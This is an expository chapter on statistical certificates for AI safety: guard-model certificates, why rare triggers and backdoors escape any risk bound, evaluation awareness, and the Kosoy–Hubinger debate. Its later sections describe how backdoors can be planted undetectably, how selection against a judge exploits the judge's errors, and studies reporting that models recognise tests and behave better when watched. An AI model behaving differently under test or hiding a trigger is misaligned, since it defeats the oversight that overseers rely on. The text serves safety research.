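A compression bound also connects good performance on new data to a property of the model, while a held-out test only measures the error rate. Qiu and colleagues trained a model that made several passes over the same 100 million tokens, and they tracked both parts of their bound. The training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the code length rose fast enough to make the bound worse. This let them predict overfitting from the training run alone and attribute it to the information the model was storing about particular texts.

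## A certificate for a safety judge

Companies that deploy language models often have a second model check the first. This safety judge, or guard model, reads a prompt and the response and labels the response safe or unsafe. The system can then block an unsafe response or send it to a person. Lamb and colleagues computed PAC-Bayes certificates for such judges. As in the recent bounds for reasoning models, the complexity term counts only a small change to an existing model, which for these judges can be as short as 80 bits.

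### The certified quantity

Suppose prompts come from some distribution $D$, and a generator $G$, the model under supervision, writes a response to each. Together they determine a distribution over prompt-response pairs. If $z(x,y)$ is the correct label for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the risk of a judge $h$ is

$$R_G(h) = \Pr_{x\sim D,\; y\sim G(x)}\big[h(x,y) \ne z(x,y)\big].$$

This error rate counts missed dangers and false alarms equally. The certificate uses $n$ labelled pairs to give an upper bound on the rate at 95 percent confidence. Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the true label, coded as 0 or 1. The Brier loss matters to operators who block a response only when the stated probability of harm exceeds some threshold.

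The decoder contains everything fixed before anyone looks at the sample, including the base guard model with its billions of weights, and none of this adds to the description length. The hypothesis is only the fine-tuning update, so the description length covers just what the judge learned from the sample. As with the bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, the base model must not have been trained on the sample. Lamb and colleagues know of no overlap between their benchmarks and the guards' training data, but the benchmarks are public, so the validity of the certificates depends on training records that outsiders cannot check.

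### An update of 80 bits

The update builds on TinyLoRA, a method that Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed to fine-tune models with very few numbers. It changes a weight matrix $W_0$ to

$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard factorisation of $W_0$, and the small matrices $P_i$ are random. Training keeps all of them fixed and adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. In the version Lamb and colleagues use, all the weight matrices in a layer share these numbers.

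The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, has 32 layers. With $u = 1$, the entire update is 32 numbers, one per layer. Rounding each to two bits leaves the values −1, 0 and 1, which the decoder multiplies by a scale to recover the size of the change. The 32 values take 64 bits. If every layer has its own 16-bit scale, the scales take another 512 bits, which is most of the 576-bit total. Lamb and colleagues therefore use a single scale for all layers, in a variant they call LoRA-GT, which reduces the total to 64 + 16 = 80 bits. Fine-tuning can then move each layer's weights either way along one fixed random direction or leave them unchanged, and the step size is the same for every layer.

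Even so crude an update can teach a model a lot. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 percent. With supervised fine-tuning, which Lamb and colleagues use, training 13 numbers raised accuracy to only 83 percent. A short description thus limits how many different updates training could have chosen, but the chosen one can still change the model's behaviour a lot.

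### From 80 bits to 27 percent

To compute a certificate, take the 80-bit update, a sample of $n = 792$ pairs and, for illustration, a training error of 10 percent.

The code must be prefix-free, so the description has to begin with its own length. The Elias delta code, a standard code for whole numbers, encodes the length, 80, in 11 bits. The total is 91 bits, or 63.1 nats after multiplying by $\ln 2$. This is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the reference prior and a posterior that puts all its weight on this judge.

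Lamb and colleagues use a form of Catoni's bound that gives the same value as the Seeger–Langford inequality, the sharper alternative to the square-root bound. It reads

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat r(h)\,\|\,R_G(h)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is $\ln(41.8/0.05)$, or about 6.7, and the right-hand side is

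$$\frac{63.1 + 6.7}{792} \approx 0.088.$$

The certificate is the largest error rate $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|p)$ does not exceed 0.088. The divergence is 0.072 at $p = 0.25$ and 0.089 at $p = 0.27$, so the certificate is just under 0.27. The judge's error rate on new pairs from the same source is therefore at most about 27 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The square-root bound would give about 30 percent. With a separate scale for each layer and the same training error, the certificate would be about 59 percent.

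Lamb and colleagues also count the bits for a few small items, such as the random seed and the choice among several configurations, which takes up to five bits. In this example, ten extra bits would add about one percentage point to the certificate. Even a judge that made no errors on the 792 pairs would have a certificate of 8.4 percent.

### Results on four benchmarks

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five guard models, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard, on each of four benchmarks. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss. Standard LoRA's certificates were all vacuous, and its updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest benchmark. The table gives the rounded ranges across the five models for the error rate.

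| Benchmark | Source of responses | $n$ | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | ten open models | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | none (prompts only) | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mistral-7B | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

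On BeaverTails the certificates are within two points of the measured test error, but the certified judges make more mistakes than the uncertified ones, by 2.1 to 6.7 points. For the smallest Llama Guard on Aegis, the test error rises from 11.8 to 28.2 percent. Lamb and colleagues trace most of the BeaverTails gap to the restricted form of the update rather than the rounding. Rounding to two bits gave the best average certificates on the two small benchmarks, while four bits did better on the large ones, where extra bits add little to the bound.

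The certificates for small samples are weak compared with trivial judges. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that 522 of the 1,680 prompts in the OpenAI Moderation set are harmful, so a judge that always answers "safe" errs 31 percent of the time. The error certificates for that benchmark, at 25.8 to 30.5 percent, barely exclude such a judge. The five Brier certificates, at 0.217 to 0.267, do not exclude a judge that always states a 31 percent probability of harm, which has a Brier loss of about 0.214.

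Egida allows a comparison with a guard that nobody has fine-tuned. For *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,000 responses to dangerous requests, many of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Llama Guard 3 8B agreed with individual raters 77.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. If its error rate on the 792 certification pairs were also about 22 percent, the bound for a hypothesis picked before the sample would certify an error rate of at most about 26 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning may well have produced a better judge, since its test error was 14.3 percent, but with so few examples the bound's penalty for even 80 bits is larger than the improvement.

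Held-out data are also a strong alternative. Lamb and colleagues found that certificates from a held-out split became tighter than theirs once the split reached about 10 percent of the data on Egida (79 examples) and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1 percent on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two methods stayed within three points of each other. The existing 33,396-row BeaverTails test set would certify the ordinary LoRA judges at about 15 percent, better than any compressed judge's certificate.

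The BeaverTails sample also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, because several annotators labelled the same prompt-response pair and several responses share a prompt. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that its 333,963 rows are annotations of 99,734 different pairs, built from 16,851 prompts. Treating each prompt as one data point would leave about 15,000 data points for certification. If the training error stayed the same, the best certificate would rise from 16.9 to about 20 percent.

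Disagreement among annotators limits how low any judge's error can be. The BeaverTails annotators agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.7 percent of the time. If this is the chance that two annotators give the same pair the same label, then even the best possible judge would disagree with at least 9 percent of the labels. Some of the certified error therefore reflects disagreement among people about what counts as harmful.

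### What "fixed generator" excludes

The certificate applies only if the generator stays fixed. Lamb and colleagues define this to mean that the generator's weights, its method of sampling text, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the distribution of user prompts all remain the same between certification and deployment. Changing any of them produces a different distribution of pairs, which the certificate does not cover.

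The condition allows the distribution to include jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, and Egida consists largely of them. But the certificate covers these prompts only as part of an average, weighted by how often they appear in deployment. If twenty styles of attack each supplied 5 percent of the prompts, a certificate of 36 percent would allow the judge to fail on every prompt in seven of those styles. An attack invented after certification changes the prompt distribution as soon as people start to use it.

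The same limit applies to mixtures of generators. The Egida responses come from ten models, and the certificate bounds the judge's average error across that mixture. If each model wrote a tenth of the responses, the judge could be wrong about every response from one model and add only ten percentage points to the average error, so a company that deployed only that model would have no guarantee.

Experiments suggest that these conditions matter in practice. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested guards on responses from ten models. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful responses that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Llama Guard 3 scored 60.0 on responses from Llama 2 and 91.2 on those from Starling. Some of the gap may come from how often each model writes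 something harmful, which also affects F1.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that avoids this problem. A language model rewrote a fixed set of responses as stories, and a human annotator confirmed that the safety labels still applied. The judge from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, missed 12 percent of the unsafe originals and 36 percent of their rewritten versions. These rates are rough because the set had only 100 responses, half of them unsafe. An operator could cause a similar shift by requesting a narrative style in one line of the system prompt.

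### When the monitored model adapts to its judge

A judge's verdicts usually affect what the monitored system does next. Suppose a judge misses one unsafe response in twenty, and an agent tries again whenever the judge blocks it. If the misses are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of twenty unsafe attempts gets through. The judge can therefore meet its certified error rate per response and still have a far higher error rate per task.

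Selecting responses by a judge's verdict can raise the judge's error rate on those responses, even without any intent to deceive. A system that writes many candidate responses and keeps one that the judge approves will tend to keep those on which the judge is wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this effect in jailbreak research. Some attack methods generate many responses and pick one that a judge considers harmful, and the paper found that they often succeeded by finding harmless text that the judge had mislabelled. In the same way, a developer who selects for "safe" verdicts would favour harmful text that the judge mislabels as safe.

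Training a model on the judge's verdicts builds this selection into its weights and produces a new generator, so the old certificate no longer applies. Lamb and colleagues point out that recomputing the certificate for an unchanged judge takes a single pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. But that judge was chosen before the sample was drawn, so an ordinary held-out bound applies and the description length no longer matters. After the first round of adaptation, the part of the certificate specific to PAC-Bayes is therefore unnecessary unless the developer fine-tunes the judge again.

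Labelling is the expensive part. A company that updates its model every week and wants all 52 of the year's certificates to hold at once with 95 percent confidence can divide the 5 percent failure probability among them. With 792 fresh pairs each week, this widens the held-out margin only from 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points, but people must label about 41,000 pairs over the year. Each sample must also be representative of deployment. If the monitored model behaves differently when it detects that a certification sample is being collected, the sample comes from the wrong distribution and the bound does not apply.

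### Average error and rare, severe failures

For some harms, an operator wants a guard that never fails. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output of a generator on every prompt. A bound on average error cannot establish soundness, because a guard can satisfy the bound and still fail, as long as its failures are rare under the sampled distribution.

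An error certificate also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. In tests by Eiras and colleagues, the guard ShieldGemma was 70 percent accurate but missed half of the unsafe responses, because most of its errors were misses rather than false alarms. On BeaverTails, where 55 percent of the labels are "unsafe", a judge with an error certificate of 16.9 percent could still miss up to 31 percent of unsafe responses.

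The problem grows as harm becomes rarer. If one response in a thousand is unsafe, a judge that always answers "safe" has an error rate of only 0.1 percent but catches none of the unsafe responses. A certificate that bounds the average error would have to be 0.01 percent to guarantee that a judge misses at most a tenth of them. With an 80-bit update, that takes about 730,000 labelled pairs and a judge that classifies all of them correctly.

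A more direct approach is to certify the miss rate using only unsafe responses. The earlier calculation still applies, so a judge that misses 10 percent of 792 unsafe responses has a certified miss rate of at most 27 percent. But the examples must come from deployment, and if one response in a thousand is unsafe, people would have to label about 800,000 responses to find that many unsafe ones. Benchmarks avoid this labeling by using prompts written to provoke harmful answers, but the certificate then applies only to those prompts, not to ordinary traffic.

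Rare but severe failures are a further difficulty. A developer can choose a loss between 0 and 1 that counts a catastrophic miss far more heavily than a false alarm, but this helps only with failures common enough to appear in the sample. Suppose that one response in a million gives usable help with a weapon of mass destruction, and that the judge misses every one. A sample of 300,000 has about a 74 percent chance of containing none of them. The certificate would then be the same as for an otherwise identical judge that catches them all. At ten million responses a day, about ten of these failures would get through daily, and the certificate would still be correct. An average error rate is a reasonable measure for frequent, reversible harms, such as insults or bad advice that a user can ignore, because the total damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of mistakes.

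## A model with a hidden trigger

A safety judge that misses one response in a million can still have a correct certificate, because the sample will probably contain no such response. A hidden trigger is the extreme case of this problem. A trigger is a condition on the input, such as a particular string of characters or a date after 2027, that makes a model switch to different behaviour. Since at least 2017, researchers have trained models that behave normally until a chosen trigger appears.

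### Two models with the same risk

Let $f$ be a classifier that labels computer programs "safe" or "unsafe" to install. A second classifier, $f^*$, gives the same answers as $f$ except that it labels every program containing a certain 16-character string "safe". Let $T$ be the set of programs that contain the string, and let $p$ be the probability that a program drawn from the distribution $D$ is in $T$.

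Outside $T$ the two classifiers have the same loss $\ell$, so those terms cancel when we subtract one risk from the other. Inside $T$ their losses differ by at most 1. Hence

$$|R(f)-R(f^*)| = \Big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[(\ell(f,x)-\ell(f^*,x))\,\mathbf{1}[x\in T]\big]\Big| \le \Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in T] = p.$$

If $p=0$, the risks are equal, and any valid upper bound on the risk of $f$ also holds for $f^*$. More data would not help, because with probability 1 no sample of any size contains a program from $T$, so the two empirical risks are also equal. This applies to every bound on risk, including one from a held-out test set.

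The computed certificates can still differ a little, because $f^*$ has a longer description. In the earlier example, a classifier of 10,000 bits with 100,000 training examples had a complexity term of 18.6 percentage points. Suppose the trigger takes 200 more bits, 128 for the string and 72 for the instruction to answer "safe". The term becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}200\times 0.693+3.0}{200{,}000}}\approx 0.188.$$

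With a training error of 3 percent, the certificate for $f^*$ is 21.8 percent instead of 21.6. Both certificates are correct. The extra 0.2 points depend only on the length of the added rule, so a harmless rule of 200 bits would add the same amount. Those 200 bits divide the prior weight by $2^{200}$. This factor would be enormous if the prior described how likely training is to produce each model, but it enters the bound only through a logarithm and a square root.

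### How many samples a trigger needs

When $p$ is above zero, the chance that $n$ independent draws include at least one trigger is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

This reaches 95 percent when $np$ is about 3, so a trigger with frequency $p$ requires about $3/p$ samples. OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which gives a realistic figure for a large sample. The table treats these conversations as if they all came from one model.

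| Frequency of trigger | Chance of appearing in 100,000 samples | Chance of appearing in 1.3 million | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 73% | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 1.3% | 300 million |
| 1 in $2^{128}$ | practically zero | practically zero | $10^{39}$ |

The last row is the chance of guessing a random 128-bit password. A low frequency in the sample does not protect against someone who knows the password, because that person can type it.

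A trigger that appears in the sample may still go unnoticed. A classifier with a 3 percent error rate makes about 3,000 mistakes on 100,000 examples. One more mistake caused by the trigger barely changes the error rate, so a reviewer would have to examine the mistakes individually to spot it.

### Distribution, loss and object

Between a certificate and the claim that a model has no dangerous motive lie three gaps, which call for different remedies.

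The distribution gap arises when the deployed model receives inputs that are absent from the sampled distribution. The 1.3 million conversations, for example, leave out business accounts, traffic through OpenAI's programming interface and all use of Codex, its coding agent. A trigger that occurs only in Codex would have $p=0$ in that sample, however many conversations OpenAI added. If such a trigger makes up a fraction $q$ of deployment inputs, the model's error rate in deployment can be higher by as much as $q$. Sampling from deployment narrows the gap but cannot close it for a trigger that depends on a future event, because no data collected before the event contain the trigger.

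The loss gap remains even if the sample matches deployment exactly. Suppose an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and a disaster has a loss of a million. A trigger that causes a disaster once in ten million cases adds 0.1 to the average loss per case but only 0.00001 percentage points to the error rate. As with the safety judge, counting disasters at their full loss does not close the gap, because the sample may contain none. If it contains none, we can conclude only that their frequency is below about $3/n$, which bounds their contribution to the average loss at $3{,}000{,}000/n$. Getting that bound below 0.1 takes a sample of 30 million cases.

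The object gap is a difference in kind, because risk is an average score and a motive concerns what a model would do across many situations, including some that may never arise. A model that aims to sabotage might never get an opportunity. Its risk would then be no higher than an honest model's, whatever distribution we sample and whatever loss we choose, so low risk does not rule out a bad motive. A model can also have a trigger without a motive, for instance because someone mislabelled a group of training examples, so failure on a rare input does not establish a bad motive.

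*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. If the class of possible models includes some that agree on every tested interaction but differ elsewhere, a finite set of tests cannot identify which of them we have. This follows almost immediately from the assumption, which is easy to satisfy because any class that can encode one extra "if" clause contains a pair like $f$ and $f^*$. But the existence of such a pair does not establish which members of the class training would reach.

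Two models can agree on every possible input and still behave differently after a little more training. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers outputs $w_2w_1x$, so the settings $(1, 1)$ and $(1000, 0.001)$ compute the same function. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product $w_2w_1$ in proportion to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, so the same step alters the second network's function about 500,000 times as much as the first's. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) uses the freedom to choose between such settings to build models that pass any test of their outputs but misbehave after one update. Learning theory treats the two settings as a single hypothesis, so a bound on risk could not distinguish them even if we sampled every input.

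### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptography also limits how well a trigger can be found by inspecting the weights instead of sampling inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on fresh applications, but the firm may keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. This kind of hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

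One of their theorems applies when the bank can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. The firm can then add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. Together, the inputs on which they disagree must have almost no probability under $D$, since the bank could otherwise find one by sampling.

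A stronger theorem applies when the bank can also read all the weights and the training data. For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, the firm can run the agreed training method on the agreed data, tamper only with the random numbers, and deliver a network that no efficient test can distinguish from one trained honestly. This relies on certain problems being hard to solve. In one case, these are lattice problems, which are also the basis for some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

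The stronger theorem rules out any efficient test that tells such backdoored networks from honest ones, even given the weights and training data. So no efficient procedure for certifying that a network has no backdoor can usually pass the honest networks and usually fail the backdoored ones. For the same reason, no efficient compression program can reliably produce longer files for the backdoored networks.

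These theorems concern a malicious trainer, and ordinary training is unlikely to carry out a cryptographic construction by accident. The networks in the stronger theorem also keep their random first layer fixed, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept for that reason. They also show that a user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the outputs. This requires the user to know roughly how far the key holder changes the inputs.

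*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit in the other direction. In a common attack, the attacker adds training examples and labels them according to a secret rule about which inputs count as triggers. If the rule reaches the model only through these labels, then the training procedure has learned it from labelled examples, and a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender both succeeded with a simple rule, and neither did better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

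The defender in this argument needs labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko points out that access to the weights does not provide them, and neither does ordinary sampling when $p$ is close to zero.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

A defender may only need to recognise a trigger when it arrives, not decide whether the model has a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a game. An attacker chooses a distribution $D$ and a function $f$ from some class. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from $D$, and the attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the class that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The trigger has to be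 random because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases look the same.

If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign labels in every possible combination. The defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The winning strategy is to train many new models on small samples of the suspect function's own outputs. Each sample is small enough that it probably misses the inputs on which $f^*$ departs from $f$. The new models then vote on the input in question, and the defender raises an alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect function. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the constants in Christiano and colleagues' proof give a winning chance of about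 98.5 percent. With $d$ at a million, the guarantee disappears.

A rare trigger barely changes the risk, which is an average over $D$, but its rarity helps the defender in this game. A function that departs from the normal pattern on very few inputs is easier to detect by comparing it with simpler functions that fit the other inputs.

Realistic limits on computing time weaken the result. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, because their workings can be hidden. For small decision trees, the defender only has to check how deep in the tree an input ends up.

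Christiano and colleagues intended the game as an analogy for deceptive models. They say its main flaw is that the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on the architecture and the training data. Retraining on the model's outputs might also reproduce the deception, since a similar learning process produced it. They see more promise in defences that examine how a model computes its answer, and in giving the defender access to the whole training run. The game also doesn't cover cues that $D$ cannot produce, because the trigger comes from $D$.

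### Tests as a cue

A deceptive model would not need a password, since it could behave well whenever an input looked like a test. Whether that could work depends on how well models can tell tests from ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use, and asked them which were which. They measured how often a model rated a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. These scores average over easy and hard cases, but a cautious deceptive model could manage with a lower score, because it could misbehave only on inputs that were unmistakably real.

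The models in this experiment answered a direct question, but test prompts can also be distinguished from real ones by a model's internal activations, without asking it anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear function of these activations separates the two in every model studied, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. Awareness can also grow without anyone training for it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stage of training for OpenAI's o3 that contained no alignment tests. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

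A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1 percent. Newer models may be more responsive. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls tentative, that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, the same line cut the share only from 57 to 53 percent.

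Anthropic's own audits also found internal signs of test awareness linked to a concrete choice, in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

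*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real situations, and surprisingly, all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did change success rates, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A model can therefore behave differently in tests and in use because it misreads the test, without any plan to deceive. Either way, the tests are sampled from the wrong distribution, so the cause hardly matters for a certificate.

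### The exchange between Kosoy and Hubinger

One response is to design training so that a model cannot tell it apart from deployment. AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger debated this idea in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post about an imitation learner.

Kosoy proposed training a predictor entirely on artificial environments, drawn at random from a prior that favours simple ones. At each step the predictor either states a probability for every possible outcome or asks its user. Asking earns nothing. In Kosoy's rough sketch, a prediction earns

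$$1-(1-a)\max_i\frac{s_i+b}{t_i+b},$$

where $s_i$ is the stated probability of outcome $i$, $t_i$ is the true one, and $a$ and $b$ are constants between 0 and 1. The trainer knows the true probabilities because the environments are artificial. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.01$, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while giving 90 percent to an outcome whose true probability is 10 percent loses about 6.4. A predictor with a nearly optimal score must therefore ask whenever it is likely to be badly wrong.

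The safety argument treats each environment as one data point. If a finished predictor makes no serious error in $n$ fresh environments, the chance of a serious error in one more draw is at most about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. Kosoy then assumes realizability, which in this exchange means we can treat the real world as another draw from the same prior. Training and deployment then have the same distribution, so a predictor has no cue to distinguish them.

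Hubinger replied that repeated testing works against a model that fails at random but not against one that fails on a cue. His example was RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody had found. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees those factors, which it could check with a single multiplication. A trainer who cannot factor the number cannot include them in a test. A model that reads text from the internet could also use weaker cues, such as the year or how closely people are supervising it.

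Kosoy answered that a predictor trained only on artificial environments would have little information about the real world and could not detect such cues. Hubinger called this a fair objection but doubted that the method could produce a competitive system. Hubinger argued that today's successful architectures suit real-world data, and that later training on such data would override whatever the system had learned from the artificial environments.

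Kosoy also had an argument for competitiveness. A malign predictor that makes a deliberately false prediction must contain the knowledge that the prediction is false. A learning algorithm powerful enough to find that predictor should also be able to find one that uses the same knowledge to ask for help. Hubinger thought the second predictor might be much more complex and harder for training to find. Neither persuaded the other, but they agreed that the main difficulty was realizability.

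Let $\eta$ be the probability of a serious error averaged over the prior, and let $w$ be the prior weight of the real environment. The real environment contributes $w$ times its own error probability to this average, so its error probability is at most $\eta/w$. If we can treat the real world as a fresh draw from the prior, we can use $\eta$ itself, and a few hundred clean environments are enough to bound it at 1 percent. If we assume only realizability, meaning that the real world has positive prior weight, we have to divide by $w$. A 1 percent guarantee for a world that takes 100 bits to describe would then need about $4\times10^{32}$ clean environments.

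Hubinger's cue relies on this division. A trainer can only run environments that need a modest amount of computation. Such an environment cannot factor RSA-2048 by itself, so it can display the primes only if its description contains one of them. That takes about 1,000 bits, which makes the environment's prior weight around $2^{-1000}$. A predictor that fails only in such environments would have an almost perfect average score, but it would fail every time in a real world where someone publishes the primes.

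Kosoy's conclusion therefore follows if the real world is like a typical draw from the prior and nobody later retrains the predictor on real data. Neither condition holds for today's leading models, which learn from internet text. Hubinger's objection requires only a cue that can occur in deployment but that the trainer cannot produce, and a model that can recognise it. Such models exist because checking a factorisation is easy, and testing alone cannot rule them out. The objection does not show that training would find one. Whether it would depends on how much weight the training process gives to such models compared with honest ones.

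## Guarantees for new environments and changed distributions

Kosoy's proposal treated each artificial environment as one data point. Robotics researchers had already used the same idea to certify controllers. The owner of a robot that has crossed a thousand cluttered rooms wants to know how likely it is to crash in a new one.

### Whole environments as data points

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) computes such guarantees for robots that steer using depth sensors and cameras. Each robot follows a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. The readings within one run depend on each other and on what the robot does, so they are not independent examples. The paper therefore counts a whole environment as one example, much as the document-level bounds for language models count a whole document.

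An environment includes everything outside the robot, such as the positions of the obstacles. Running a policy in an environment produces a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the robot collides with something and 0 otherwise. If the training environments are independent draws from one distribution, the PAC-Bayes inequality applies with environments in place of examples, policies in place of hypotheses and cost in place of loss. It then bounds the average cost of policies drawn from the posterior when they run in new environments.

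In one simulation, a wheeled robot drove for five seconds at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders. It chose among 50 policies, which the prior weighted equally and which differed in how sharply they turned away from nearby obstacles. With 100 training environments, the certified upper bound on the collision rate was 17.8 percent at 99 percent confidence, while the true rate, estimated on a further 100,000 environments, was about 8.7 percent. With 10,000 training environments, the bound fell to 9.6 percent and the true rate was 8.3 percent.

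This small number of environments is enough because the KL divergence from a uniform prior over 50 policies is at most $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats. A more flexible controller with ten adjustable parameters crashed less often, in about 7.5 percent of environments, but its certificate from 100 environments was weaker, at 22.4 percent. Majumdar and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose where a robot arm should grip an object. With 2,000 training objects, they certified a success rate of at least 70.6 percent, and the arm picked up 82 percent of 1,000 new objects.

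A simulator also makes a held-out test easy to run. Testing on the 100,000 extra environments would certify a policy chosen beforehand to within half a percentage point, so the PAC-Bayes certificate is mainly useful when environments are scarce, as real ones usually are. In the paper's hardware experiment, Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 simulated environments to certify that a small drone would avoid obstacles 88.6 percent of the time, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. That result is encouraging, but at 95 percent confidence, 20 flights cannot rule out a success rate as low as 72 percent. The theorem also doesn't cover the step from the simulator to the real drone.

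*Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2020) extended the method to deep networks that steer a drone and a four-legged robot. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) reports growing use of PAC-Bayes bounds in robotics. As with the earlier certificates, a "new" environment is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the training environments. The operator therefore has to know in advance that deployment will use that distribution, and the certificate does not cover a trigger that the distribution never produces.

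### Limits on how far the distribution moves

The simplest way to relax this condition is to limit how much more common any input can become. Let $D$ be the training distribution and $D'$ the deployment distribution, and suppose that no input is more than $\Lambda$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$. If the correct answer to each input stays the same, then

$$R_{D'}(h)=\sum_x D'(x)\,\ell(h,x)\le \Lambda\sum_x D(x)\,\ell(h,x)=\Lambda\,R_D(h).$$

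With $\Lambda=10$, a certificate of 2 percent becomes 20 percent, and with $\Lambda=50$ it becomes 100 percent, which is vacuous. The bound can still be useful for very rare failures. If a certificate on $D$ limits some failure to one case in a million, the limit on $D'$ with $\Lambda=10$ is one in 100,000.

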